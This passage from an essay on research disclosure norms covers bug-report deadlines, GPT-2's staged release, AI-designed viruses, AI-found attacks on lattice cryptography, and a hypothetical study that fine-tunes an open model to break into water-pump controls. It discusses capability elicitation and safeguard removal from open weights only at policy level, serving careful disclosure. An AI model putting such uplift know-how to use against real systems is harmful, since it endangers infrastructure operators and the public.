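By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's headline figures are 629 patched out of 5,087, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it misses anything that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. Still, most of the reported open-source flaws had no known fix. If Anthropic keeps to its deadlines, it may have to publish some flaws while they can still be exploited.

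The people receiving the reports are part of the bottleneck. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 public reports, the maintainer had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. Delay also makes secrecy less useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them, and the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws first, though the ledger's totals alone cannot confirm this.

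The method works much less well for biological findings. If the wheat team privately warned the fungicide's maker, the company could not send a patch to every field, and a 90-day deadline would pass with nothing fixed. The team would do better with an agreed endpoint, like the kind in the 2024 US guidance, and a fixed date for an independent reviewer to reconsider the decision.

Coordinated disclosure worked for the AI-designed proteins because the weakness was in screening software that a few companies could update. Authors with a risky biological result should therefore look for the part of the problem that someone can fix quickly. For the wheat team, the fix might be a test farmers could use to check their fields for the resistant fungus. Breeders and plant health agencies could develop it in private before the team posted the preprint.

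### What the authors still get

The methods differ in how much of an ordinary preprint's value they preserve. For the wheat team, the trade might look like this:

| Method | Priority | Feedback | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted preprint | For the claim, less surely for the genetic change | On the argument, not the missing data | Probably, as a preprint |
| Managed access | Yes | From approved applicants | Yes |
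| Hash commitment | Yes, once the team opens the file | None until then | None until then |
| Coordinated disclosure | Yes, if the team dates its report | From the people it tells | After the delay |

Priority is the easiest to keep. Feedback is harder, because someone with an unexpected objection has to see the data, and the team may not have thought to invite that person. Credit depends on employers and funders. The student who presented the wheat result cannot submit a string of characters as a thesis, and a hiring committee will not count one as a paper. Universities could help by letting examiners read a sealed thesis in confidence, so that the most junior member of the team is not harmed by everyone else's caution.

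### When the announcement is the hazard

None of these methods removes what Bostrom calls the idea hazard once the authors announce a result. A redacted wheat preprint would still reveal that one small genetic change defeats the main fungicide. A trained reader would learn that the change is worth looking for and probably wouldn't take long to find.

Exact numbers can narrow a search further. Trail of Bits compared Google's published limits with earlier research and identified the calculation that Google had probably made more efficient and the obstacle it must have overcome. Trail of Bits did not recover the circuit, and it thought that knowing the earlier work made talk of secret attacks less frightening. But a capable rival could start from the same information.

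How much an announcement reveals depends on what adversaries already suspect. Cryptographers have expected quantum attacks of this kind for decades, so Google's announcement mainly changed the expected date, which people who need to replace old systems can use too. If nobody had thought to look for resistance in the wheat fungus, announcing it would reveal more.

The wheat team could ask a few plant scientists, in confidence and without mentioning its result, whether they would expect such a change to exist. If most said yes, a redacted preprint would reveal little and would warn farmers. If they were surprised, it would be safer to publish only a hash, with no title or subject, and tell plant health agencies privately.

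## Papers that reveal dangerous AI capabilities

In machine learning, researchers often build on a preprint within days of its posting on arXiv, months before a conference accepts or rejects the paper. Some well-known papers never appear anywhere but arXiv. AI companies sometimes publish reports only on their own websites, where no outsider screens them.

An AI paper can also come with a trained model, and anyone who downloads it needs only a powerful enough computer to use it. A reader of the wheat preprint would still need a laboratory and some skill with fungi.

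### Ethics review after posting

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest AI conferences. Under its 2025 rules, an existing preprint did not count against a submission, even if it named the authors. Reviewers who saw an ethical problem could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers. That group could comment on the paper but not reject it, though the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

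NeurIPS authors submitted by 15 May and received decisions on 18 September. A preprint posted on the day of submission would probably have been online for weeks before an ethics reviewer opened the paper. The conference accepted about a quarter of the roughly 21,000 papers it received that year, and a rejection did not remove a paper from arXiv.

The rules for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let authors submit work that was already on arXiv. ICLR itself also put submissions online, without the authors' names, while reviewers were still reading them. The public could therefore read a paper before any ethics flag, even if its authors had never posted a preprint.

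NeurIPS has one check that can come before a preprint is posted. When authors submit a paper, they fill in a checklist that includes an item on safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. But they answer it themselves, and many have already posted the paper by then.

### GPT-2 and the argument over publication norms

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged the field to explore assessing risks before publishing work in areas of special concern. They also suggested sharing some work only with trusted organisations, and letting people use a model through a central service without releasing the model itself. In April 2018, OpenAI wrote in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

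In February 2019, OpenAI posted a paper on its website describing GPT-2 and its results. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. So it released only a small version with the paper and withheld the training data, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

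Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of shutting out academics who could have studied the model. In August, two recent graduates released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. Withholding the full model had therefore held off a competent copy for about six months, and OpenAI's paper had supplied much of what the graduates needed to make it.

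OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk. It shared the model privately with several universities, whose researchers tested how credible people found its output and whether extremists could adapt the model. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little to prevent, and nobody ran a comparison that could show which.

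The debate then turned to what others in the field should do. NeurIPS required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, recommended that research leaders consider harmful uses earlier in a project and that conferences review risk separately from scientific merit. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of how much publishing research helps attackers and defenders came out of the same debate.

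### Four things a team can release

OpenAI did not make a single decision about GPT-2, because it had several things to release. An AI paper can involve four:

- the *claim*, which is that a model can do something, and how well
- the *method*, which is how to get the model to do it, or the technique that the model discovered
- the *data or code*, such as training examples, test questions and the programs that run them
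- the *model weights*, which are the learned parameters that make up the trained model

Model weights usually help a reader the most, because anyone who has them can run the model privately, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. The claim that a capability exists usually helps the least, though it can still be an idea hazard if nobody had thought the capability possible.

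If a team posts a full training recipe, withholding the model may do little to limit access to it. Someone with the method, the data and enough computing power can often rebuild the weights, as the replication of GPT-2 suggests.

### What laboratories do now

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, assuming that somebody else would try. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they reported that even this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company already considered below its high-risk threshold. OpenAI released this claim, an outline of the method and the ordinary weights, but withheld the weights of the deliberately dangerous version.

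Sometimes a laboratory reports that a model was tested for dangerous capabilities but not whether the tests found any. In its May 2025 report on Claude 4, Anthropic stated that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and that the company does not publish the results.

Laboratories also differ on how long secrecy should last. OpenAI's 2025 policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software leaves the timing of disclosure open by default, while Anthropic has promised to publish, within a fixed period, the flaws it commits to. Open-ended timing helps when a repair is slow, but outsiders cannot tell when a delay has gone on too long.

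Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has delayed a paper for safety or for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its competitive position.

Anthropic's work on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, is a clearer example of review before release. An Anthropic researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, asked academics to confirm the result, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it published a full description of the attack and simultaneously alerted the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST was still reviewing HAWK as a candidate, so publishing the attack could stop people from adopting a weak scheme. The designers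 later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* on bioRxiv. The team, led by Samuel King and Brian Hie, used the Evo family of genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) related to a well-studied one that infects *E. coli*.

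The researchers tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli* that the original virus could not infect. Doctors hope to use such viruses against bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill.

King and colleagues' preprint reported that AI models could design viruses that infect bacteria, and it described the method. The base models' weights were already public. The main protection was that the models' developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. King and colleagues then trained the models further only on one family of viruses that infect bacteria, so they had no design for a human virus to withhold.

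The claim still carried an idea hazard because it was evidence that a model could write a whole, working viral genome. Geneticist Craig Venter told *MIT Technology Review* that he would have "grave concerns" if someone did the same with smallpox or anthrax. A team that tried would need suitable data to fill the gap in the models' training, which other researchers have partly filled for Evo 2.

bioRxiv's screeners had a day or two to consider all this. They could judge fairly quickly that the viruses themselves did not threaten people. Judging how far the method would transfer to other viruses takes knowledge of both virology and machine learning, and a volunteer could easily have only one of them.

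### Four papers on lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic posted four papers on lattice cryptography in its public GitHub repository. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. Lattice cryptography protects data by relying on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST chose it for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

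The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind those two standards. That evening, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists launched the day before, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to the assessment, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest version of either standard.

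The result matters because it slows how fast the attacker's work grows with *n*, the size of each building block in the lattice. If the work grew exponentially, like 2ⁿ, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². With the number of blocks fixed, the new algorithm's work grows more like *n* to the power of log *n*, so the same doubling would raise it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures leave out the enormous extra factors that make the real attack hopeless. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the speed-up applies to a kind of growth they do not use.

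CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices that lack the special structure the attack exploits.

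Anthropic shared the results with several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before release. It also gave drafts to the US government. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers heard of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. By the last week of November, enough people knew for rumours to spread, many of them much worse than the truth.

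The title leaked before Anthropic released the papers. On 29 November, someone who knew it posted a hash commitment to it without first adding a random number, so anyone could check guesses against the hash. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, names the poster as Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) credits the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. Michael DeBono, a security researcher, used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, puts the match at 7:10 on Monday morning, about 11 hours before the release. The title named both the type of algorithm and the type of lattice, which was enough for Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, to explain the main consequences on a blog that day.

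Aaronson thought nobody was in immediate danger and could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Kobeissi complained of an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and asked why outsiders had been left to assure people that their cryptocurrencies were safe. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) blames the people who speculated and wishes they had waited for the disclosure.

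Two weeks was a reasonable time for experts to check a surprising result, and they had reached a verdict by the time the papers appeared. The mistake was to hold back the claim along with the method. Anthropic could have announced early that it had a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems, that the attack did not threaten systems in use, and that the papers would follow on a stated date. Specialists would have learned roughly what they learned from the leaked title, and everyone else would have had less reason to fear.

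A broader reassurance would have been misleading, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

### The weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the NSA said AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". A US official said this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

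Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

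The public therefore has little more than a deliberately vague version of the claim. The warning is still useful because the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so an organisation can protect itself by adopting those standards without knowing which older system is weak or why. A vague warning about the wheat fungus would be much less useful, because no replacement fungicide is available.

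Vagueness also caused some confusion. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but on the same day it and two other US bodies issued a joint statement denying an "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a method, so a weakness that poses no immediate danger can still expose information that must stay secret for years.

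Outsiders can't check the claim. The best independent support comes from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he called the discovery "valid" and confirmed that it concerned algorithms in use, but he gave no specifics. Academic cryptographers want more detail. CIRG has urged AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Such negative results could reassure people without revealing an attack.

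Secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too, and the joint statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that someone might steal the methods, since attackers have often breached AI companies. Repairs can also give hints. thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older cryptographic method. Quantum computers threaten P-256 anyway, so the move doesn't prove that it is the weak one, but an attacker deciding where to look would surely notice.

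It is also unclear when the methods should be published. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, while Britain aims to complete its national move by 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will set a faster timetable for retiring the old standards but has given no dates. Even after everyone has moved, a published method could help someone decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. Here too, a fixed review date would work better than a promise to publish "when it is safe".

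| Case | What became public | What limited the danger | Who saw it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed viruses, September 2025 | Claim and method; base weights were already public | The models' training left out viruses that infect people | At least bioRxiv's screeners |
| Attack on HAWK, July 2026 | Claim and method | HAWK was still only a candidate standard | Its designers, academics, the US government and industry partners |
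| Lattice papers, November 2026 | Claim, method and proofs | The attack is far too slow to use | Several CIRG members, other cryptographers and the US government |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | A vague claim | Secrecy, and a replacement that already exists | The US government |

In the three cryptographic cases, the companies released less when a result posed more danger to systems in use. Anthropic also withheld the weights of the models that produced the lattice results, though it would probably have done so anyway for commercial reasons.

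### A capability evaluation, item by item

Suppose a university group tests whether a freely downloadable AI model can break into the software that controls water pumps. The group builds 40 test systems on its own computers. The original model gets into 3 of them, and after two days of further training on rented hardware, it gets into 14. Manufacturers have already fixed the flaws in 31 of the test systems, but the flaws in the other 9 still exist in products on sale. The group wants to post the result on arXiv and submit it to NeurIPS.

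The group should first tell the manufacturers about the nine unfixed flaws, and give the model's developer and the national cybersecurity agency a draft. These organizations can reduce the danger and may notice something the group missed.

The preprint can include the claim and both scores. Water companies need to know that the danger has grown, and "3 out of 40, rising to 14 after two days' training" is far more useful to them than "some risk". The group could leave out the model's name, but if there are only five plausible candidates, an attacker could try them all in an afternoon. Naming the model adds little risk and lets other researchers check the result. The group can withhold the manufacturers' names until they have fixed the flaws. The preprint should also state what the group did not show, for example that the model can reach a pump that isn't connected to the internet.

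The group can publish its full method for measuring success, including how many attempts the model had and whether a person helped, because a score of 14 means little without these details. It should withhold the training recipe that raised the score from 3 to 14, because the recipe would help an attacker directly and a water company hardly at all. Approved reviewers should be allowed to check the recipe.

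The code that scores the tests is harmless and can go online. The nine systems with unfixed flaws and the records of successful break-ins should stay private. The other 31 systems look safe to post, but a manufacturer's fix protects a water company only after the company installs it, and some companies take years. The group could ask the cybersecurity agency how many pumps still run the old software, and wait if most do.

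Another reason to withhold the test systems is that AI developers might train future models on them, which would spoil the test. The group should state this reason separately. Otherwise readers may think that everything it withheld was dangerous, or that none of it was.

The group should not release the weights of the model it trained. Defenders can learn what they need from the scores, and reviewers can test the model on the group's computers without taking a copy. The ordinary model is already public and can't be recalled, so withholding the new weights only keeps back the increase from 3 to 14. Even that depends on the recipe staying private, since anyone with the recipe and the training data could make the same model in two days.

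Before a group uploads a preprint, someone outside the group should read the whole package as an attacker would, because small oversights can reveal what the group decided to withhold. A paragraph hidden from the PDF with a comment mark is still readable in the source files on arXiv. A link in the preprint might lead to a code folder that a student left public.

### What the four positions would advise

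People who think posting is not publication would tell the group that its preprint won't harm its chances at NeurIPS, and that it should label the paper as unreviewed. They could add that other researchers may find mistakes in the scoring before the conference does. They would have no advice about the recipe or the weights, because their view is about the paper's standing.

People who regard posting a preprint as release would want the group to settle all four items before uploading it. They would want the group to ignore the conference's ethics review, which comes too late to contain anything. They would worry most about the recipe and the weights, and would probably prefer to wait for an outside reader even if a rival group might post first.

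People who want earlier decisions would ask why the group trained the model further. It could have tested the ordinary model, reported its result of 3 out of 40 and never created the dangerous version. The group might answer that attackers will train the model anyway, which was OpenAI's reason for doing the same with gpt-oss. That is a good answer, but the group should have given it to a reviewer before the two days of training and agreed then on who could use the weights and when to delete them.

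Defenders of open posting would put the claim, the measurements and the scoring code online immediately. They would accept a delay in publishing the nine unfixed flaws, as is usual in computer security research, and would want a written reason and a review date for anything else the group withheld. Some would object to withholding the recipe, because other academics could use it to build defences and a determined attacker might work it out in a month anyway.

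None of the four groups has a reason to hide the claim for long or to rush to release the dangerous weights, and all could accept that manufacturers should hear about unfixed flaws first. They would mainly disagree about releasing the training recipe, which depends partly on how hard the result is to reproduce without it. The research group could test this by giving a few skilled colleagues the preprint without the recipe, on a secure computer, and seeing how long they take to reach 14 out of 40. Withholding the recipe protects very little if they manage it in a weekend, but is probably worthwhile if they are still stuck after three months.
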